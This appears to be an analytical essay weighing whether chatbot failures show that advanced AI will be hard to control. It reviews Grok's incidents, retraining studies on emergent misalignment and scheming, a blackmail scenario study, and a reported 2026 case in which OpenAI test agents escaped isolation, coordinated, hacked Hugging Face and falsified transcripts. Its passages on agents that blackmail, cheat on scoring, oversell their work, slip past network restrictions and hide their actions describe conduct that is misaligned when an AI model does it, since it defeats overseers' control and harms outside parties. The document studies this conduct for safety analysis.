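*Switching off* is the most dependable repair, and governments can do some of it themselves. The news channel Cheddar reported that a Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok on 9 July 2025 after the chatbot posted vulgar remarks about President Erdoğan. Switching a chatbot off shows only that somebody can stop it. It also stops the useful answers, so a company will soon want the chatbot back, as xAI did.

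*Rollback* shows that a developer can undo a change, provided it has an earlier version without the fault. OpenAI had one when GPT-4o began flattering people. Going back one model would not have ended ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which had begun several versions earlier. An old version can also cause the problem, as xAI found when it accidentally restored Grok's discarded instructions.

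*Restricting use* leaves the model unchanged and limits who can use it, for how long, or which of its answers reach them. Microsoft's cap on Bing's conversations and output filters are both repairs of this kind. The cap kept users out of the long sessions that Microsoft had blamed for the threats. Microsoft began raising the cap within weeks, which it presumably would not have done if the threats had come back, so it may have fixed something else as well.

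Patching a chatbot's instructions can change its typical answers within hours. After Grok 4 picked up the name MechaHitler from the web, xAI told it in the system prompt not to trust outside sources about its identity, and to avoid searching for them. The company later added "even when asked" (Willison, 2025), presumably because a user had asked Grok to search. Such changes do steer the chatbot, but the developer has to think of each case in advance or wait for a user to find it.

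Retraining might remove a tendency that a prompt can only suppress. The day after Grok praised Hitler, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said that fixing the chatbot would probably take retraining. She said that anything xAI could do before launching Grok 4 that night, such as adding filters or editing the prompt, would be "Band-Aids". xAI blamed the instructions instead, though eWeek reported that the company also said it had restored stricter safeguards.

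| Repair | Example | What it demonstrates | What it may leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Grok's text replies, July 2025 | Stopping | Everything, once the chatbot returns |
| Rollback | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Undoing | The training process that produced the fault |
| Restricting use | Bing's limit on turns | Stopping, for some uses | The model's tendencies |
| Patching instructions | Telling Grok not to search for its own identity | Steering typical behaviour | The tendency that the instruction counteracts |
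| Retraining | Removing the reward that favoured goblins | Steering typical behaviour | Traces that appear only under unusual prompts |

None of these repairs guarantees behaviour on every input, and a developer can carry out any of them without knowing why the model misbehaved.

### Whether Grok's repairs lasted

Grok is the hardest test of the optimists' reply because xAI has had to repair it so often. The journalists Charlie Warzel and Matteo Wong, quoted on ayjay's blog, wrote that no other major chatbot had "gone ballistic in the same ways". Other developers' repairs might last much longer.

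xAI fixed the February fault by deleting a line from Grok's prompt. Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone. But xAI did not fix the process that had let one person do this. Early on 14 May somebody again changed the prompt without permission, according to the company's statement in The Decoder (2025), and Grok began bringing up false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in unrelated conversations.

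Grok was behaving normally again the next day. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists what xAI promised: more checks in its code review, measures to keep employees from changing the prompt without authorisation, constant monitoring, and a public copy of the prompt. When Grok later cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, xAI blamed the same unauthorised change. Less than two months after these promises, the old instructions returned to Grok's prompt, and the overnight monitoring missed the result.

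In both February and May, Grok roughly followed its prompt. xAI could steer the model through the prompt but couldn't control who changed it. These incidents are therefore poor evidence that chatbots are hard to repair, though they do support the argument from carelessness, which requires only that a company's careless habits continue after each repair.

Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are better evidence, because nobody seems to have told it to make them. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that users found Grok doing this when asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his position, although its system prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides. It did not do this when asked about the best kind of mango. When asked whom "one" should support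 instead of whom "you" support, it gave a longer answer that drew on a range of sources.

xAI changed the prompt twice within a few days. The first change told Grok not to take its preferences from its developers' public statements, and came with a note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The second was the instruction to rely on independent analysis, not on Musk's or the company's views. By promising a fix to the model, xAI conceded that it was using the prompt as a stopgap.

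Four months later Grok was praising Musk extravagantly, claiming that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. xAI seems to have deleted many of the posts. The praise did not break the July instruction, which only concerned Musk's own opinions. Both faults could come from a single tendency to side with the owner. If so, xAI fixed one symptom and another appeared, as MIRI would predict. But Musk blamed users for manipulating the chatbot, and some people certainly would try to get it to say ridiculous things about him. The two episodes suggest a common cause but don't prove one.

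The image scandal took much longer to repair and did far more harm. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an analysis which found that Grok's image generator produced up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours in late December 2025. Users only had to reply to a photograph with a request such as "remove her clothes". *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January a post from Grok's account had admitted to "lapses in safeguards" and said the company was urgently fixing them.

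On 9 January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported. This reduced the number of people who could use the tool but did not change what it would make. Five days later X announced that nobody, paying or not, could use the Grok account to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked the generation of such images where they are illegal. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California were investigating, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

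Journalists tested the new curbs. The Washington Times (2026) found the next afternoon that people who had not paid could still edit images. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters in February got Grok to produce sexualised images of people even after telling it that the subjects did not consent. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which covers the same test, adds that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the same numbers. xAI had changed how its most visible product usually behaved but left much unchanged elsewhere.

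Complaints continued all year. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in June the magazine WIRED found Grok still hosting explicit fake images of famous women, and that xAI removed the images WIRED had found. xAI had failed to clean up old images, but this doesn't show that Grok would still make new ones. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission was still investigating in early December.

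Chicago Policy Review compares repairs like these to "patching holes on a dam that is about to burst", but it isn't clear that xAI was trying to prevent the failures. It had marketed a "Spicy Mode". Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. X's three annual reports on risks to the public, which EU law requires, never assessed Grok. Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed the safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If so, the slow repair is better evidence of what xAI wanted than of what is possible. That explanation is weaker for the period after mid-January, when two countries had blocked the chatbot and several regulators were pursuing the company, but nobody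 outside xAI knows how hard it tried then.

### Whether retraining reaches the cause

Researchers have tested the deepest kind of repair on emergent misalignment that they created on purpose. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Other models seemed normal after training on the same insecure code given to users who wanted it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching.

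In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and then reversed it. Training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance worked as well as training on insecure code. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. They compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, which separates the activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

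Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to write in the voices of many characters during pretraining, including villains. They think further training on bad examples from one narrow area then makes a villain the character the model is most likely to answer as.

Researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure answers and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, the rate of misaligned answers to their 44 test questions had fallen to 0.1%, which was one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on good health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The repair took about a fiftieth as many examples as the insecure training, and the researchers did not have to identify each kind of misaligned answer. This is probably the best experimental evidence for the optimists.

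On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above normal levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the model trained on secure code. Training on good advice about another subject seems to have mostly suppressed the spread of misbehaviour and left much of the insecure coding in place. Wang and colleagues say they have shown only that this type of misalignment is easy to reverse.

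Later experiments give conflicting results on how robust the repair is. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) paired each of 12 kinds of bad training with each of 12 kinds of good training. In three open models, little misalignment remained after most combinations, and it made little difference whether the good examples resembled the bad ones.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a flaw in their first results that might also affect other studies. They alternately trained a model on risky and on safe financial advice. At first it recovered within about 40 safe examples and stayed well behaved through another round of risky ones. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the repaired model again. This suggests that a model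 can seem repaired for superficial reasons, though they tested only one mid-sized model, so it doesn't overturn OpenAI's result.

Repairs can also wear off. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models first in one direction and then in the other, and found that after both good and bad training they quickly returned to their starting point, however long the first stage had lasted. This tendency helps the developer if the model was sound before something went wrong, as GPT-4o was, but works against the repair if the fault came from pretraining. Good training also does not always undo bad training. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), repeatedly misaligning and realigning a Llama 3.1 model did not restore its earlier state, even with the same dataset. Training on a popular set of helpful and harmless examples lowered its unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first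 round, and the score later settled at about 0.77.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the villain character. They found misaligned-persona features in four open models, then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activated them. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. By strengthening single features, they could get an otherwise well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Training on a few hundred good examples makes the model less likely to write as the villain, but probably doesn't remove its ability to do so. To remove the character altogether, a developer would have to filter the text and pretrain again, which would cost as much as a new model and remove a lot of fiction from the training data.

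In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed how a repaired model can pass its tests and still be faulty. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. On the usual test questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", it gave almost no misaligned answers. When a system prompt asked for answers as Python strings, which resemble the insecure-code training, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The untouched model's rate was zero.

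That is still only about ten answers in 2,400, so the 10,000 examples had repaired most of the damage. The gap was far larger when bad examples were mixed with good ones, as they usually would be in a real training set. Models trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary answers gave misaligned replies less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test, but 22.3% of the time with the Python cue. In both cases, a developer who ran only the standard test would have seen almost no misaligned replies.

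Another of their experiments may help explain Grok. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it in the system prompt that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". This technique, called inoculation prompting, gives the model a reason for the bad answers so that they affect its character less. The model then behaved much better without the prompt. But it misbehaved especially often when given a prompt that matched lines xAI had blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler. The same lines did not have this effect on an ordinary GPT-4.1. This supports the suspicion that xAI's instructions triggered a weakness already in its model, and that deleting them did not remove the weakness. The evidence is indirect, since GPT-4.1 is not Grok and the test questions were harmless, while Grok was replying to hateful threads.

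The hardest fault to test for is scheming, in which a model pursues an aim while hiding it from the people in charge. In 2025 Schoen and colleagues, working with OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to train models not to scheme. The training only partly worked, according to a summary in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026). The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and when the researchers removed that awareness, misbehaviour reliably rose. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a model that had almost never misbehaved in evaluations.

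When misbehaviour falls after such training, the model may have become less inclined to scheme, better at recognising tests, or both. The rise shows that some, but not necessarily all, of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising the test. Tests may also overstate how much scheming there was to remove. According to the 2026 paper, models sometimes misbehave in experiments to please researchers who seem to expect it.

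### When repair after the fact is enough

To repair a system after it fails, people have to notice the failure, still be in a position to act, change or stop the system, and then check that the repair worked. This gives four conditions:

1. The failure is visible.
2. The harm is bearable.
3. The developer can still stop the system.
4. The system does not hide.

Chatbots usually meet the first condition because so many people use them. Users spotted Grok's faulty prompts in both February and May, before xAI had announced anything. It probably helped that X is public. Flattery took longer to recognise as a fault, and the goblins took months to recognise. In the Python-string experiment, nobody would have seen the fault without guessing what might trigger it. A system inclined to avoid correction might fail in ways that look like bad luck, such as the subtle sabotage Adler worries about.

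Developers can monitor a model's internal features as well as its behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. A developer who monitored the feature would have had an early warning.

A fault is "bearable" here if people can still correct it afterwards, which is a low standard. According to Vergnolle, Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, and no later patch undoes the harm to those children. But xAI, the courts and the regulators could all still act. Whether people could still act after a superhuman system failed depends partly on what they had let it run. A faulty system can do limited damage as an adviser whose work somebody checks, but it could do a great deal if it ran a power grid. Barnett and colleagues expect intermediate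 systems to help because developers would meet the same faults at lower stakes first.

All the companies could stop their chatbots, and so could several governments, except where a model's weights were public. A system that wanted to avoid correction would have a reason to interfere with the off switch, since retraining could change its goals. Tests have shown early signs of this. MIRI cites Apollo Research's finding that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to write self-spreading programs and left hidden notes for later copies of itself, in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions. The testers caught these attempts, so the third condition held.

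Most of the chatbots in the well-known incidents did not try to hide what they were doing. When users asked Grok in February 2025, it told them about its instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk. Newer models meet the fourth condition less well. Chicago Policy Review quotes an outside organisation that evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and did not believe it could gain much evidence about the model's alignment, because the model was so good at telling when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily hiding anything, but its developer has less reason to trust a good result.

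The third premise of the argument is therefore wrong about some incidents. If a bad line in a prompt was the whole cause, deleting it removes the problem. When the cause was in training, repairs have greatly reduced the bad behaviour without clearly removing it. That is often good enough for a chatbot, because somebody will report what remains and the company can patch it again.

That reply is much weaker for a system that tries to avoid correction, because the four conditions could then fail together. A chatbot may fail one of them while the other three hold, so people still get another chance. A system that hides its faults could wait to act until nobody was able to stop it or the damage was too great to undo. Repeated repair could make this worse. If developers train only against the misbehaviour they catch, a system can improve its score by behaving better or by concealing more, and they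 can't tell which from its behaviour alone. They might be able to tell from readings of internal features such as the toxic persona, which don't depend on what the system reveals. But OpenAI tested that method on a model that had no reason to conceal its fault, and OpenAI already knew about the fault.

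## How controlling a capable agent differs from controlling a chatbot

The argument's fourth premise is that controlling superhuman systems with present methods is at least as hard as controlling chatbots. Such systems would almost certainly be agents, so the closest available test of the premise is to compare chatbots with the agents that companies already run. An optimist can accept all the argument's claims about Grok and still reject the premise, because much of what made Grok hard to control doesn't apply to an agent that fixes software. But agents are also hard to control in ways that chatbots never were.

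### What makes a chatbot harder

Grok took messages from anyone on X, including people trying to get it to praise Hitler. A company's internal coding agent takes instructions from staff, who have little reason to provoke it. The agent is less protected when it reads web pages or emails, since strangers can hide instructions there.

Chatbot developers also struggle to specify what they want. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o's personality to feel intuitive without being flattering, and xAI wanted Grok to be politically incorrect but well substantiated. Developers have no simple way to test whether they have got either balance right. An agent's assignment is often easier to check. If an agent is asked to repair a program, for example, the developer can run the program to see whether it works. The most important rules for agents are also less disputed. People often argue about whether a chatbot's answer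 about abortion is biased, but hardly anybody thinks a coding agent should be allowed to break into another company's servers.

A developer can also limit what an agent can do, for example by giving it access to one folder and no network connection, and by having a person approve any action that deletes data. These limits don't help with a rude chatbot, because it only writes text, and the text is what people object to.

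A company that can't keep its chatbot polite might still run a very reliable agent if the agent's tasks have clear checks. But such checks also invite reward hacking, since there is often a way to pass them without doing the job.

### What makes an agent harder

An agent may take thousands of steps before anyone checks them, and small failure rates add up. If an agent does something forbidden in 1 of every 10,000 steps, and the steps are independent, it has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in a 1,000-step task. In practice the steps aren't independent, and one forbidden step that works, such as finding a password, can make many more possible.

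Checking an agent's actions one at a time may not catch an unacceptable sequence. OpenAI describes a model it was using internally that took a series of steps to get around a scanner and openly said that this was why it took them. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the outcome. OpenAI concluded that a model that works over long periods can learn what an approval system misses. The company paused the model's internal use and rebuilt the safeguards to judge whole sequences of actions.

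An agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo. xAI could delete a hateful post, though people who had seen it might still remember it. If an agent copies private data to an outside server, its developer may be unable to get all the copies back.

An agent can also hide a failure more easily. A chatbot's failure is usually the text itself, which the user can see, but someone who gives an agent a long job often sees only the finished product and the agent's own summary. Alexander's worry about AI that behaves only while someone is watching therefore applies much more naturally to agents.

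Future agents may also keep learning while they work. Pope and Belrose are optimistic partly because developers can reset a system's memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Steven Byrnes objected that a system that learns continually will have changed by the time it has read the morning newspaper, which casts doubt on the earlier experiments. Belrose answered that developers can include the learning in the experiment by letting the system learn in several environments and watching what happens. Another commenter thought that someone who had studied him closely for a year could still predict his behavior after he read the newspaper. Byrnes agreed that one newspaper was probably harmless, but he was thinking of how a person's values can change over years in a job, which is much harder to reproduce in a laboratory.

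### Whether each generation can help control the next

Sam Marks suspected that he and the optimists were thinking of different ranges of capability. He worried most about systems much smarter than the smartest people, and was very optimistic about staying safe with language models below that level. If others on both sides are divided in the same way, they can agree about every chatbot incident and still disagree about superhuman systems.

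Pope and Belrose extended their claim to superhuman systems. They argued that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, up to very high levels of capability. People would supervise a slightly smarter system with help from one they already trusted, then use the new system to supervise its successor, so they would never have to supervise a vastly smarter system by themselves. Belrose added that this approach requires developers to keep adjusting a system's weights directly, but doesn't require future systems to resemble today's chatbots.

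The reasoning moves from one generation of AI to the next, so it depends on what each generation passes on. A critic in the same discussion accepted the conclusion if each generation can ensure that the next is aligned in a strong sense. But perhaps people can only get useful work out of each new generation while using monitoring and audits to keep it from causing a catastrophe. The critic thought that would be valuable but would not clearly carry over to later generations. Systems smarter than humans might all be pretending to be aligned, in which case every generation would look like a success until the tasks became too hard for anyone to oversee and the systems turned on people.

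Honest errors could also accumulate. If each handover succeeds 95% of the time and nobody can repair a failed one, ten in a row succeed about 60% of the time. At 99% each, they succeed about 90% of the time.

Commenters also disagree about whether speeding up safety research with AI would help, since AI would speed up other research too, including work on more dangerous systems. One pointed out that a runner who is losing a race gains nothing if everybody speeds up. Another replied that the amount of work matters more than the pace. If a lasting solution to alignment takes less research than building an uncontrollable system, people could reach it first, provided they use the AI for alignment research.

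The critic who questioned what gets passed on was hopeful about using roughly human-level systems for safety research. But he still put the risk of catastrophe from systems with exactly human abilities at around 15% on the default path, because companies would want to run huge numbers of them at high speed.

### What agents do in experiments and at work

Pessimists often cite *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as office agents. In the best-known scenario, a model running a fictional company's email system read that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. When the model's assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.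 Telling the models not to do such things reduced the misbehaviour but did not eliminate it.

In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room and the agent could cancel the call for help. MIRI quotes the finding that most models were willing to let him die "in this artificial setup".

The usual objection is that the scenario was contrived. The researchers closed off the harmless options, so the model had to choose between failure and harm, and they put the affair and the plan to replace the model close together in a few emails. The model may have been continuing a plot like those of the thrillers in its training data. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged these limits and knew of no case in which a deployed model had behaved this way.

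The researchers also tried to find out whether the models believed the scenario. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested. This suggests that the blackmail rate was lower because the model sometimes noticed that the setting was artificial. But a model's stated belief is not a reliable guide to what produced its answer, and a 96% rate in a scenario built to produce blackmail is almost no help in estimating how often an office agent would blackmail anyone. The study is still good evidence that the developers had not ruled out the behaviour.

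Agents' less dramatic faults are much more common. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, argues in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that AI systems regularly oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. In the passage MIRI quotes, he adds that they often seem to "try" to make sloppy work look good. MIRI also cites a user who caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks. The model apologised, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.

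People complain about this as they would about a bad contractor, but they put up with it because the work is still useful. It is stronger evidence for the fourth premise than the blackmail is. Nobody set these agents up to fail, so the fault lies in their typical behaviour, which is the one thing developers are good at steering in chatbots. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix it, and an optimist can fairly expect progress, although training against the sloppiness that people catch could also teach an agent to hide it better.

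### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents did serious damage outside a laboratory, and nobody had scripted their actions. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses on its commercial products so that it could measure the models' full ability.

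OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to exchange notes and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's accompanying technical report. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

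OpenAI let Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent made itself an organiser and sent out hundreds of assignments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered often unreliable.

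Most of the trouble came from tasks that could not be done. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents quickly worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but the test's published description led them to expect a check on how they got each answer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

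Many agents recognised that they were going too far. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes one that noted in its reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope", but also that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, and carried on. Another stopped over the same doubt until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Some refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI's training had evidently taught the models something about right and wrong, but many of them did not act on it under pressure from a difficult task and other agents.

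OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. As one of the research model's training runs went on, its agents cheated in more elaborate ways and probed their surroundings more often. The more serious kinds of unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. Some of this behaviour had earned high rewards, which reinforced it. OpenAI learned this by reviewing the records afterwards with better monitoring tools, much as it had learned about the goblins.

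The agents also tried to hide what they had done, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile completely with METR's finding. OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people as well as the automated scorer. The agents also wrote quite openly about the deception in their reasoning, where a person or another model could read it.

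Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the July attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. These incidents make it harder to blame the July attack on one careless developer than it was with Grok.

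### The three rebuttals, applied to agents

The day after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, experts disagreed about whether anything had gone out of control. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent had not gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, though it did so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, agreed that there was no sign of malicious goals, but said that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task.

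The later reports support Hobbhahn's view. By the time of the attack, many of the agents had stopped working on their own tasks, and some had noted that they lacked permission. One can argue that a user who jailbreaks Grok is steering it, but that defence fails here because the only people giving the agents instructions in July worked for OpenAI. Woodward is right that the agents showed no malice, but the fourth premise doesn't require malice. It is enough that an agent pursues its assigned goal by means its developer would forbid.

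The reply that developers weren't trying very hard is better supported here. OpenAI's product safeguards were off. When it later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, adding the system prompt and surrounding software from its products reduced the tendency by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had not run its software for detecting signs of misbehaviour in agents' written reasoning on these tests. According to OpenAI, the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that the tests appeared poorly isolated and poorly monitored. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, thought the company should have cut the test environment off from the outside world completely.

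Pessimists can accept all of this and still point out that the isolation was switched on. OpenAI had tested it and was relying on it, and the agents got past it by finding previously unknown weaknesses. The model that evaded a scanner did so in ordinary internal use, with an approval system running. A hundredfold reduction also helps less when agents can recruit one another. A hundredth of 700 attackers is seven, and the July message board began with one agent asking for help. This calculation is crude, because product safeguards would also have made the other agents less likely to join in.

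OpenAI also missed chances to intervene that had nothing to do with safeguards. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the agents' activity, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI had similarly launched GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. These missed chances support the argument from carelessness more than the claim that nobody could have controlled the agents.

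OpenAI's first repair failed within days, which counts against the optimists' third reply, that engineering progresses through such repairs. After the agents' activity crashed an internal service on 4 July, OpenAI closed the holes it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents found a new way to reach the internet and set up another message board. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in.

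The incident was a near miss when judged by the four conditions for repairing a system after it fails. The damage was bearable, and OpenAI could stop the tests once it knew what was happening, but the failure was barely visible and the agents were experimenting with ways to hide. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

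### OpenAI's pauses and its new ways to stop a model

Events in August and September 2026 tested this pessimism. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused work on its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Under a new rule, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it advertised as the world's "most intelligent and aligned" model.

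On 20 September an agent in a training task got past the network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot a question. This time the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

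OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models until 1 October. In a statement reproduced in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company admitted that its safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks are acceptable) had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power an "aspirational north star".

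This was clear progress compared with July, when the alert that exposed the agents came eleven days after they reached the internet. By then they had broken into another company. In September the agent only asked a chatbot a question. But OpenAI had spent a month strengthening its isolation, and an agent still found a gap in it. The off switch also failed, though apparently because it broke and not because the agent resisted.

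In October OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models any internet access during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It described the rest of its new arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Teams of its strongest models now continually try to break out of the isolation so that the company can close the gaps they find, which is a small working example of one generation of AI helping to control the next.

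According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system of the same name can stop any research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. The system works even if a researcher has not written a stop function into a program. This is a real improvement in the ability to stop a system, and nothing comparable appears in the chatbot incidents. However, the 35 seconds begin with the decision, and in June the staff on call looked at an alert and decided not to intervene.

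In the document, OpenAI also concedes to the pessimists that it does not yet think alignment alone can be relied on to prevent harm, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed summary in a Japanese news outlet. While a model is still in research, the company therefore relies on isolation and monitoring. Once employees start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment, supported by classifiers and monitoring. It tests the model's alignment before allowing this use. But isolation protects people best while the model is least useful, and OpenAI has to loosen it to benefit from the model.

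Kelsey Piper expects human oversight to shrink as well, despite the July attack. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand the work of developing AI to AI. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People would read reports by AI systems on experiments that other AI systems had run. Piper argues that there isn't enough human attention to follow so many agents. METR's investigators had already run into that problem, with 70,000 messages to get through.

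OpenAI says it will push for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call from Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow down so that safeguards could catch up, which TechSpot reports helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Both companies still plan to automate research, with each generation helping to build and check the next, much as Pope and Belrose proposed. However, they are starting while OpenAI still says it cannot rely on alignment alone.

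## How much chatbot failures should change expectations

Nobody can test whether developers will be able to control superhuman systems until those systems exist. A chatbot failure can only make loss of control look more or less likely, and probability theory gives a way to work out by how much.

### What one incident is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that even careful developers using present methods will fail to control superhuman systems, and then a chatbot praises Hitler. To revise this starting figure, called a prior, they have to estimate how likely such an incident was if control is going to fail, and how likely it was if control is going to succeed. The first estimate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If the incident was equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the figure should stay at 30%, however shocking the incident was.

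The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. A 30% probability of failure gives odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. If the incident was 1.5 times as likely in a world where control will fail as in one where it will succeed, the new odds are about 0.64, a probability of about 39%. If it was only 1.1 times as likely, the new odds are about 0.47, a probability of about 32%.

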